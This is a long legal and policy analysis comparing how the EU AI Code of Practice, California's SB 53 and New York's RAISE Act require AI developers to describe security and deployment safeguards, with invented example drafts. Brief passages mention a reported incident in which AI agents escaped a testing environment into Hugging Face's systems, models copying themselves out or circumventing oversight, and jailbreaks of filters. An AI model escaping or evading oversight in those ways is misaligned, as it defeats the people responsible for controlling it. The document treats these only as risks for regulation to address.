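Eight of the 25 objectives are much easier to satisfy because they require only the "reduction" of a risk. One is to reduce the risk of social engineering, meaning attacks that trick staff into giving up access, and the listed safeguard is email filtering. A yearly reminder to be careful would also reduce that risk a little, but a developer couldn't substitute it for filtering because its safeguards must still meet the Security Goal.

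The AI Office will often see the justification late, because developers submit it with the Model Report, around the time of release. By then, the substitute safeguard may have been protecting the weights through months of training.

### Where the requirements loosen

Five of the listed safeguards apply only "as appropriate": encryption, confidential computing, outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). The encryption entry calls for weights to be "always encrypted" in transport and storage, which is hard to reconcile with "as appropriate". Under the glossary's definition of "appropriate", a developer must still adopt these safeguards where they are necessary, but the phrase weakens its duty to explain departures from the list. A developer that considers confidential computing inappropriate for its model can argue that it has not departed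 from the list and so need not justify a substitute. A careful drafter would explain the choice anyway, because the Model Report must still show how the safeguards meet the Security Goal.

The entry on outside security reviews has a second condition, because its objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate". A company with a strong security team can therefore argue that it doesn't need an outside review. The Code is stricter about tests for dangerous capabilities, where having a strong internal team doesn't exempt a company from using outside evaluators.

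Measure 6.2 also allows developers to introduce the safeguards in stages as a model becomes more capable. This is sensible early in a training run, when the model would be of little use to a thief. A description should therefore specify the trigger for each stage, for example "confidential computing from the first test result at our High tier". Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a missing safeguard is overdue or not yet required.

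The largest exemption from Commitment 6 covers models that are less capable than at least one model with openly downloadable weights, since a thief would gain little from stealing them. The Code sets criteria for "similarly safe" models but none for this comparison. A model could be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at virology. The Code's recitals favour reading its terms in light of systemic risk, which suggests that such a model should not qualify. A developer that relies on the exemption should report the comparison for each dangerous capability.

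According to AI Frontiers, the Code also does not cover models that a company trains and uses only for its own research. These may include its most capable model, which would be the one most worth stealing. General measures such as network security and background checks would often protect these models' weights too, but the developer would not have to tell the AI Office how.

### Who sees the detail

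As with deployment safeguards, the framework needs only a high-level description of the security safeguards for each tier. The detail belongs in the Model Report. Point 3 of Measure 7.3 requires the developer to describe:

- its Security Goal;
- all the security safeguards it has implemented;
- how they meet the goal, including how far they align with international standards or other relevant guidance;
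- why any substitutes achieve the objectives of the safeguards they replace.

The developer must also attach any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and outline new security safeguards it plans for future versions.

The file for inspection under Measure 10.1 must include a "detailed description" of deployment safeguards, but this requirement does not cover security safeguards. So although the Code lists security safeguards in more detail than deployment safeguards, it never expressly requires developers to describe the security safeguards in detail. This is most likely because a full account of a company's defences would itself be worth stealing. The AI Office will hold unredacted accounts of several leading companies' defences, and Measure 7.7 allows developers to send it the Model Report through a sufficiently secure channel that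 it specifies.

For the same reason, any published summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security safeguards, without sensitive details. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on several promises. Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 22.9 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. The study also acknowledges that complete openness about security could undermine it, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure rather than weak protection. A developer can avoid that ambiguity at little risk by publishing its Security Goal, since knowing which attackers a company prepares for helps an attacker much less than knowing how its defenses work.

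Developers must also normally send the AI Office an initial report within five days of finding, or having good reason to suspect, that someone has stolen a model's weights or that a model has copied itself out of the developer's systems.

### Reactions to Appendix 4

Security specialists appear to have published very little on whether Appendix 4 is adequate. *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*, in the trade magazine Security Management, summarised the list without judging it. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* welcomed the Code and noted that the final text reflects many of the company's own recommendations, such as red-teaming and bug bounties. HackerOne sells such services, so its approval is weak evidence that the list is sufficient.

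The clearest criticism came from industry while the Code was still a draft. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called the draft's security requirements, including those on stored weights, "overly prescriptive". It asked for measures based on outcomes and for more reliance on existing technical standards. The final Code partly meets these requests by allowing substitute safeguards and having developers compare their safeguards with international standards. But the listed safeguards remain the default, and a company that prefers its own method has to justify it in writing.

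Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, was more worried about whether companies could comply, and in August 2025 he doubted that they would meet the Security Goal by mid-2026. He expected protecting against insiders to be the hardest part, because a company has to assume that any employee may be compromised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that security still varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public security commitments.

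Campos also cares more about assurance that safeguards work than about lists of them. He would rather have a cybersecurity expert examine a company's defences and confirm the level they reach than read the details himself. By that standard, the condition on outside reviews weakens Appendix 4 more than its vague adjectives do, because the companies with the largest security teams have the best argument for skipping the reviews.

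The Code's drafters do not appear to have responded specifically to comments on Appendix 4. In a statement on the whole chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also urged the Commission to review it regularly, for instance every two years, and asked the AI Office to publish guidance on new developments between reviews.

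## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask for

The state laws are much shorter than the EU Code and contain no list of example safeguards or security objectives. A large developer must publish a framework covering ten subjects, and safeguards come up mainly in four of them. The published text matters more than it does in Europe because neither state law gives officials an unredacted copy like the one the AI Office reads in private.

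California's list is in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code, and New York's is in section 1421 of its General Business Law. New York's legislators copied the Californian list almost word for word, as a comparison of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Under both laws, a framework covers the developer's way of:

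1. incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them;
3. applying mitigations to catastrophic risks, based on the results of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments, and the adequacy of the mitigations, as part of a decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company;
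5. using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. using cybersecurity to stop insiders and outsiders from altering or moving unreleased model weights without permission;
8. spotting critical safety incidents and dealing with them;
9. running internal governance that makes sure staff carry out these processes;
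10. managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while the RAISE Act requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them.

Subjects 3, 4, 5 and 7 deal with safeguards most directly. None of them names a particular safeguard, sets a required strength or specifies a test. Both statutes open with long lists of definitions, but neither list includes "mitigation", "adequacy", "effectiveness" or "third party".

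Both laws set a low minimum standard by defining a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a document with no protocol for reducing any risk would not qualify. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, described the duty more loosely, as explaining "whether and how" a developer reduces catastrophic risks. Under that description, a developer might comply by truthfully saying that it does not reduce them. The statutory definition should prevail over a committee's paraphrase, but even a weak protocol would satisfy the definition.

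### Applying mitigations

Subject 3 partly covers the trigger, one of the five questions. The framework must base safeguards on the results of the developer's own assessments. The developer still chooses the thresholds and needs only one, since both laws make multiple tiers optional.

The clause covers the activity of applying mitigations, and a company can describe that activity without describing any safeguard. An invented company might write:

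> "When an assessment shows that a model has reached one of our thresholds, our safety team selects mitigations in proportion to the risk, and our engineers put them in place before release."

A reader learns who chooses the safeguards and when, but not what they are. An enforcer could reply that a developer cannot describe how it applies mitigations without naming at least one. That argument is sensible, but California's drafting history weakens it, because legislators deleted a clause about the mitigations themselves about three weeks before the governor signed the bill.

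Both laws also exclude from their definitions of catastrophic risk any risk from information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore need not describe a filter that only blocks textbook chemistry. The exception is harder to apply when every fact is public but the model puts the facts in order, fills the gaps and corrects the user's mistakes. Such help probably has no "substantially similar" public source, so a careful drafter would include the safeguards against it.

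### Reviewing adequacy before release

Under subject 4, the developer describes how it reviews, before deploying a model, whether its safeguards are adequate. Neither law sets a standard for adequacy, whereas the Code's corresponding term, "appropriate", includes robustness under attack. A framework written under either state law can name the executive who approves a release without stating the grounds on which that executive would refuse.

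The clause also does not prohibit a release after a bad review. Only the developer's own framework can do that, and if it does, the developer has to follow it.

The state laws seem to reach further than the Code in one respect, because subjects 4 and 10 both cover models that a company uses only internally. Internal use can be dangerous. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Subject 4 applies only to "extensive" internal use, but neither law defines the term. A drafter can choose a trigger for it, such as the first time more than 50 employees can use a model or the first time it runs overnight without supervision.

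### Third-party checks of effectiveness

Subject 5 is the only one of the ten that mentions the "effectiveness" of safeguards, and only in connection with outside assessors. It doesn't require a developer to use outside assessors at all, sets no minimum for the time or access they get, and doesn't require them to be independent of the company that pays them.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the developer's report on each new model to state how much access outside assessors had before release and for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or on what they could disclose. These details would have made the assessments easier to judge, because a favourable verdict after six weeks of testing with the filters switched off is much stronger evidence than one after three days with the finished product.

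Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. Neither state requires developers to disclose similar limits on testing before a release.

### Cybersecurity for unreleased weights

Subject 7 is the only clause on security safeguards in either list. The Code has 25 objectives on the same matter.

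The clause refers to "internal or external parties" but does not specify how capable they are. A company could comply by truthfully describing its practices, whether it guards its weights against a careless contractor or a foreign intelligence service. A developer that has already written a Security Goal for the AI Office can supply the missing detail by copying that goal into its public framework.

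The phrase "unreleased model weights" is ambiguous. It could mean weights that the developer has not made available for download, including those of a model that customers use through a website, or only the weights of models that the developer has not yet launched. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a thief gains just as much from the weights of a model already on sale. Drafters can avoid the ambiguity by following the first reading.

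The clause covers unauthorised "modification" and "transfer" of model weights. An intruder could modify the company's own copy, for instance to remove the model's refusals or plant hidden behaviour. But an intruder who runs the model on the company's servers without the usual filters has neither modified nor transferred the weights.

It is also unclear whether a model that copies itself out counts as a "party". The Code lists this danger under insider threats. In the state laws it fits better under subject 10, which covers models that circumvent oversight, so a framework written for both the Code and the state laws should address it under both headings.

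### How California's wording changed

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to write a "safety and security protocol", a forerunner of today's framework. According to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, the protocol had to state its compliance requirements objectively and in detail, and to identify tests. The bill required enough detail for the developer or a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed the protocol. No later Californian text gives drafters as useful a standard for how much detail to include.

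SB 1047 would also have given officials more to read. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that the Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted protocol on request, and that outsiders could have examined and replicated the safety test results. A late version of the bill exempted the protocol from the state's public records law, which would have let a developer be frank with the state without making the details public.

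SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces every version, shows that an amendment that summer added the duties on safety protocols. The 8 July version required a developer to describe nine subjects "in specific detail", including its mitigations, how it assessed their effectiveness, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments. A week later an Assembly committee also required developers to state what they would do when a model reached each threshold and, from 2030, to undergo annual outside audits. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them.

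The audits disappeared on 2 September. On 5 September, the last amendment removed the words "in specific detail" and rewrote the whole list.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Enough to check compliance | "In specific detail" | None stated |
| Safeguards | Reasonable safeguards compulsory | Describe the safeguards and how the developer assesses their effectiveness | Describe the approach to applying them |
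| Shutting a model down | Must be able to | Must disclose whether it can | Not mentioned |
| Repeating the tests | Results open to replication | Describe how far outsiders can reproduce assessments | Not mentioned |
| Outside audit | Required | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Officials' access to redacted passages | Attorney General, on request | No provision | No provision |

The row on shutting a model down shows the general direction. In two years, shutdown went from a required safeguard to a required disclosure to not being mentioned in the text.

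The last amendment also expanded the July list to cover reviewing the adequacy of safeguards before deployment, the use of industry standards, and internal governance. The enacted list is therefore broader, though it requires less about each safeguard.

The committee's September analysis lists "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the concessions to the bill's opponents. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted it amended. Anthropic supported the bill. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had gone into print only late the week before.

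The effect of deleting "in specific detail" from SB 53 is uncertain. When legislators remove a phrase, courts often infer that they did not want its effect, and on that basis California does not require specific detail. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July, before the deletion, that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards", and it repeated those words in September, after the phrase was gone. The committee apparently never thought that "specific detail" set a standard for the safeguards themselves. The deletion mainly removed an argument that an enforcer could have used against a vague description.

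### How New York's wording changed

The bill that Hochul signed in December 2025, S 6953-B, resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It, too, called its document a safety and security protocol, and a developer had to:

- describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, including cybersecurity against sophisticated attackers;
- describe in detail how it tested whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
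- keep records of its tests and their results in enough detail for third parties to repeat them;
- give the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division the protocol on request, with only those redactions that federal law required;
- put appropriate safeguards in place, and not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

At least one law firm's summary of the December act lists an annual independent audit among its requirements. The signed text contained no such requirement, so anyone relying on summaries should check them against the bill.

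Hochul signed the RAISE Act reluctantly. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about phrases such as "unreasonable risk", which leave companies unsure what the state will accept. Her complaint was about the clarity of the law, not how precisely companies describe their safeguards.

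The March 2026 amendment replaced the whole December article with one that follows California's. It removed the requirements to keep records for repeating tests, give officials access on request and have appropriate safeguards, as well as the prohibition on risky deployment. It also extended the words "in detail" from the testing procedure to all ten subjects.

Borgia, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, sees many conceptual similarities between the old protocol and the new framework, but thinks the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. This comparison describes the two documents fairly but leaves out the obligations around them. The December text also regulated developers' conduct and what officials could read.

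The amendment also reduced what developers must report to New York when safeguards fail. The National Law Review's list of reportable incidents, which appears to be based on the December text, includes a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and the theft of model weights. Under the amended act, as in California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A company could therefore publish a description of its security, have its weights stolen, and not have to report the theft to either state unless it led to death or injury.

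### Does "in detail" make New York stricter?

There are good textual reasons to think so. New York's legislators worked from the Californian list and changed the words that introduced it. Courts usually assume that a deliberate departure from a model text has a purpose and that every word in a statute has an effect. If "describes in detail" meant the same as "describes", the extra words would be redundant. The timing also supports this reading, because California had deleted "in specific detail" only four months before New York's amending bill appeared in print. "Handles" also suggests actual practice a little more strongly than "approaches", though little should depend on a choice between near-synonyms.

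The New York act opens with a finding that not all developers provide information that is "consistent and sufficient", and that disclosures should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". California's act has almost the same finding, so the finding cannot explain a difference between the two acts.

However, the amendment was meant to bring the act closer to California's, as Davis Polk notes, so the governor seems unlikely to have accepted a much heavier duty through the words "in detail." The amended act defines sixteen terms, but "detail" is not one of them. A court asked to fine a company up to $1 million for too little detail might well give the company the benefit of the doubt. The phrase may also simply be left over from the December text.

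*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the act as closer overall to California's SB 53 but calls some provisions "a marked departure".

The stricter reading seems the better one, but it changes less than it first appears to. "In detail" governs how much a developer has to write about each subject, and the subjects are mostly processes. Suppose a company has written this for subject 4:

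> "Before each release, senior leaders review whether our safeguards are adequate."

That might do in California. For New York the company could expand it:

> "The head of safety sends the test results and a written opinion on our safeguards to a five-member committee at least ten days before release. Four members must approve. The committee records its reasons, and any member who disagrees may appeal to the board."

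The second version is much more detailed and more useful for holding the company to account, but it still does not name a safeguard, say how strong it is, or describe a test of it. A developer could write its whole framework this way, satisfy the "in detail" requirement, and still leave readers unable to answer the questions about measure, standard and evidence.

An enforcer would have the best chance with subject 7, which covers "cybersecurity practices", because it is hard to describe a practice in detail without mentioning something concrete, such as encryption or access controls. The argument is weaker for subject 3, which covers the act of applying mitigations.

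A developer covered by both laws will probably publish one framework and should write it to New York's standard, since California's law doesn't penalise extra detail in itself. However, the company has to comply with whatever it writes, so extra detail adds to its obligations.

### The transparency report

A developer's framework covers all of its frontier models, while each transparency report covers one. The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The rules are nearly identical in California and New York.

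Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must list seven items: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Only the restrictions have much to do with safeguards, and a restriction in the terms of service does not by itself prevent prohibited use.

A large developer adds summaries of:

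- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to fulfil its framework's requirements for the model.

Neither law sets a length or level of detail for a summary, and New York's phrase "in detail" applies only to the framework. Developers can put all of this in a system card, which most of them were already publishing before the laws existed.

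The first two summaries concern how dangerous the model is. The list does not include results of tests on safeguards, whereas the July 2025 version of SB 53 expressly required the results of any "risk mitigation assessment". That version also required a developer to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold, what the developer did as a result, why it deployed the model, and the limitations of the assessments behind that decision. The final version dropped all of these requirements, though a developer that summarises its assessments honestly will often mention the threshold.

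The fourth summary can still include the results of safeguard tests. If a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will spend 300 hours attacking the biology classifier before release, it has to summarise that step when it reports on the model. But if it promises only "appropriate testing", "we carried out appropriate testing" is arguably a sufficient summary. The wording of the framework therefore largely determines how much the public learns about the safeguards on each later model.

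SB 53 includes a sentence, absent from the RAISE Act, that encourages but does not require developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

### Redactions

Both laws let a developer black out parts of its framework and transparency reports where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer decides what is necessary. It must then describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the full text for five years. An invented example for stored weights:

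> "[We removed two sentences that name the supplier of our key-storage hardware and the buildings where we keep it. Publishing them would help an attacker choose a target.]"

A reader now knows that the missing passage concerns the supplier and the locations, not a test result.

The grounds for redaction fit some safeguard details better than others. A classifier's exact blocking threshold could help someone stay just below it, so public safety is a fair reason to remove it. Knowing that a classifier exists, or that outsiders tested it, rarely helps an attacker. A developer that redacted such facts as trade secrets would have a weaker case, especially if its competitors publish theirs.

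These redaction rules give a cautious company a reason to write less. A developer that writes a detailed paragraph and blacks out half of it has to explain the redaction and keep the original, while one that writes a single general sentence has to do neither. New York's "in detail" requirement makes the general sentence less attractive, but California's text does nothing to discourage it. It is better to write the full version first and then redact it, which also gives the company a record to produce if an official questions the public text.

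Neither statute gives officials a routine way to see redacted text. Both California's law and New York's amended act require the company to keep the unredacted copy. The only document that a large developer routinely sends each state in confidence is a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This summary need not describe any safeguards. It is normally due every three months. A developer can change that schedule by notifying California in writing, but New York has to agree to the change.

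### Who can ask for more detail

In California, it is mainly the legislature that decides what frameworks must contain, because SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on their content. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations, but only to recognise federal incident-reporting rules as a substitute for the state's own. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to three definitions concerning which models and companies the law covers. Any Californian guidance on how much to write about a safeguard would therefore not be binding on developers.

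New York gave its regulator more discretion. Section 1429 lets an office within the Department of Financial Services adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. The office may also consider further "reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency, such as having developers send it their frameworks. Another example, "sharing plans and protocols", is badly punctuated and could mean either plans for sharing information after an incident or handing over safety plans in general.

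The office could use these powers in three ways that matter to a drafter:

- It could define "in detail", for instance with a template that asks for the measure, trigger, standard, evidence and exceptions for each safeguard.
- It could require developers to publish facts that the transparency report now omits, such as the results of tests on safeguards.
- It could collect frameworks directly. Section 1429 does not state whether these would be the redacted or the full versions. If they were the full versions, the office would regain much of the access that the amendment took away from officials.

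A rule requiring a particular safeguard would have a weaker legal basis, because section 1429 covers reporting and publication. The office might also be able to request safeguard details through the disclosure statement that large developers file every two years, which must contain "all the information required by the office". But the act lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts for that statement, so a request for details of a classifier would seem out of place.

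By early December 2026 the department appeared to have proposed no rule on the content of frameworks. It has concentrated on setting up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that DIGIT had made its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act. The state's summary of developers' duties at that point mentioned publishing a framework but gave no guidance on what to put in it. On 10 November DIGIT opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the Attorney General, who brings lawsuits under the act, announced a unit for that purpose, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney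 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Developers will therefore probably have to write their first New York frameworks without an official account of what "in detail" means.

Governor Hochul said in September that New York could go beyond requiring developers to describe their safeguards and also require specific ones, such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). SB 1047 contained a similar shutdown requirement.

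At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. State-licensed examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, and DIGIT could limit developers' use of computing power where necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The examiners would address the weakness in subject 5, since a developer could no longer report that it had used no outside assessors. Snyder argues that the examiners need the same technical background as the companies' own researchers, so that companies cannot run "circles around them". If the bill does not pass before the legislative session ends with 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

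## Checking one safeguard description against all three regimes

The three regimes overlap enough that a developer can write one description of a safeguard and adapt it for all of them. They differ most in who reads the description and how much evidence must go with it.

| | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail on deployment safeguards | High-level in the framework; every safeguard, its robustness and its limits in the Model Report; "detailed" in the file for inspection | How the developer "approaches" applying them | "In detail", how the developer "handles" applying them |
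| Detail on security safeguards | The attackers to withstand, every safeguard, and a justification for each substitute | Practices that secure unreleased weights | The same, "in detail" |
| Safeguards prescribed | Deployment: none, but they must be robust under attack. Security: a list, or equivalents | None | None so far; the governor has raised a "kill switch", as Spangler reported |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Tests under attack, with results and random samples | How the developer uses outside assessors, if at all | The same, "in detail" |
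| Who sees the full text | AI Office | Nobody outside the company as a matter of routine | The same, unless the regulator makes a rule |
| Redactions | In the AI Office's copy, only in Model Reports and only where national security law requires them; wider in public summaries | For trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation | The same as SB 53 |

In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) say it is unclear what California and New York are meant to do with companies' risk reports, since neither state's law offers a way to analyse them. Anyone judging a framework under either law therefore needs their own method.

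### Three drafts of one safeguard

The company and its drafts below are invented. It wants to describe how it keeps a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

> **Draft A.** "When a model reaches our High tier for biology, we apply appropriate mitigations before release."

> **Draft B.** "Before we release a model at our High tier for biology, we filter what users send and what the model replies, monitor accounts for signs of weapons work, and open the advanced biology functions only to users whose identity and employer we have checked."

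> **Draft C** adds the following to the end of Draft B: "Before each release, an outside team sends the filters 2,000 requests for prohibited help, drawn at random from a set that biology graduates wrote using published jailbreaks. The filters must stop at least 1,900 (95 percent, plus or minus about one point). If we learn of a method that gets past them, we block it within seven days or suspend the biology functions. The filters are weaker in languages other than English and do not read images."

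| Question | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Exceptions | No | Partly | Partly |

Even Draft C is incomplete. It states that vetted users get more functions, but not whether the filters still apply to them or who may switch the filters off.

The margin of error in Draft C follows from its success rate and sample size. At a success rate of 95 percent over 2,000 requests, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.49 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about one point either way. With 200 requests, the margin would be about three points. The Code's glossary, by Samwald and colleagues, lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance among the ways to show that a test is sound, so a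 drafter who gives the sample size is supplying information the AI Office will look for.

Filters that stop only 94 percent of such requests would still pass this test by chance about one time in thirty. The margin also covers only sampling error, so it would be no wider if the graduates had written 2,000 easy requests.

A rate per request can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried twenty rewordings of a request would have about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the account monitoring should catch a user who tries twenty times, but the company would have to test the two safeguards together to know how often such a user succeeds.

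METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a different kind of standard for a similar biology tier. Its hypothetical developer must verify that red-teamers cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any request, in thousands of hours of testing. A company could pass the 1,900-request test even if its safeguards had an undiscovered universal jailbreak, so Draft C would be stronger with both standards.

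### The drafts under each regime

In the next table, an asterisk marks a result that depends on an uncertain reading of the law. "Not covered" means the company would need another passage on the subject.

| Duty | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, framework: safeguards needed at the tier | Fails* | Plainly meets | Plainly meets |
| Code, Model Report: all safeguards, robustness, limits | Fails | Fails | Arguably meets* |
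| Code, file for inspection: "detailed description" | Fails | Fails | Arguably meets* |
| SB 53: applying mitigations | Arguably meets* | Plainly meets | Plainly meets |
| RAISE Act: applying mitigations, "in detail" | Fails* | Arguably meets* | Plainly meets |
| Both state laws: outside assessors | Not covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

Draft A does best in California because it describes an approach, though a vague one, in which the company assesses the model and then applies unspecified measures. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a large company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks. The statute's definition of a framework makes that claim a little too strong, but the definition applies to the document as a whole, so a court could accept Draft A as one sentence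 in a framework that is more informative elsewhere.

ARI presented the RAISE Act as the better model because it required reasonable protections. New York's legislators removed that requirement four months later, so the phrase "in detail" is the only remaining textual basis for failing Draft A in New York.

Draft B is probably what most drafters should aim for in a framework, and it is enough for the Code's clause on safeguards at each tier. But Measure 1.1 also requires a high-level description of the measures a developer uses to adhere to the whole chapter. METR reads this as covering Commitments 2 to 6, including Commitment 5, which requires robustness under attack. If METR is right, the company should add at least a sentence on how it tests the filters. That takes little work, so a cautious drafter would add it without waiting for the AI Office to settle the point.

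It is less clear whether Draft B meets New York's requirements. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, describes the act's framework clause as using the same language as California's. On that reading, Draft B passes easily. On the stricter reading, the company should also describe how it applies the safeguards, such as which team sets up the filters, who confirms they are running, and what happens if they are not ready by the release date.

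Draft C raises two doubts under the Code. The Model Report must cover *all* deployment safeguards, and Draft C doesn't mention refusal training. If the company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, as nearly every developer does, the description is incomplete. The second doubt is whether stopping 95 percent is "sufficiently robust". The Code sets no number, so the answer depends on how the company releases the model and on what the other 5 percent yields, since a textbook paragraph matters much less than a working protocol.

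Draft C contains more than the state laws require, and the company must then keep to all of it, including the seven-day deadline. The draft partly covers the use of outside assessors, because an outside team measures the filters, but it leaves out whether outsiders assess how dangerous the model itself is.

The sentence on weaknesses needs care in public. Naming the languages in which a filter fails would direct attackers to them, so the company could publish this instead:

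> "[We removed a list of languages in which the filters perform less well, because publishing it would help people evade them.]"

A developer could sensibly put the pass mark and the repair deadline in its framework, each model's score in both the Model Report and the transparency report, and the full list of exact weaknesses only in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office.

### A security sentence

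Security descriptions can fail in the opposite way. This invented sentence borrows the Code's definition of a non-state external threat:

> "Our safeguards for High-tier weights should stop ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who have major attack infrastructure, several months, €1 million and no access to our systems when they start."

The safeguard description answers two of the five questions, giving a trigger and an unusually good standard but no measure, evidence or exceptions. It supplies part of the Code's Security Goal but leaves out insider threats. The Code also requires the Model Report to list the safeguards themselves.

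Under SB 53 the same sentence might fall short altogether. The statute requires developers to describe their approach to "cybersecurity practices", but the sentence states a goal and no practice. It also omits internal parties, whom the clause expressly covers. A plainer sentence, such as "We encrypt stored weights, and two employees must approve every copy", clearly meets the Californian clause and arguably meets New York's, but it would not tell the AI Office which attackers the company has in mind. A developer under all three regimes needs both sentences, plus one on testing, such as "an outside team tries to steal the weights every year, once as intruders and once with an employee's login".

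### Comparing two versions of a framework

The same questions work for judging whether a framework has become more precise over time. The reader first has to match the clauses by subject, because companies often reorder their documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025) has done this in a table that sets the Code's provisions on safeguards beside several companies' frameworks and gives the date of each. The Code was published in July 2025, after OpenAI's April version and before Google DeepMind's September version, so a gap in OpenAI's text cannot be a failure to follow the final Code.

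METR's example framework is a neutral test case because no real company's reputation is at stake. METR has published the August and November 2025 versions side by side. One clause on protecting weights in the biology tier changed as follows.

| Question | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | None named | None named |
| Trigger | Before developing a model that reaches the tier | Before beginning development |
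| Standard | RAND's third security level | The same |
| Evidence | None | "Independent assurance" that the safeguards meet the level |
| Exceptions | None | None |

The revised clause is a few words longer and now provides for evidence, because someone outside the security team has to confirm the level. The change to the trigger is harder to score. The developer no longer has to predict what a model will be able to do, but the new wording is less clear about which models it covers. A scorer should record the words that earned each answer, so that a colleague can disagree with a particular judgement. The scorer should not add the answers into a total, because a clause that gained evidence but lost its standard would appear unchanged.

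The August version of the example framework described filtering dangerous biology out of the training data as a way to help "prevent" a model from reaching the tier. The November version replaced "prevent" with "delay". The measure is the same, but the claim is weaker and probably more honest.

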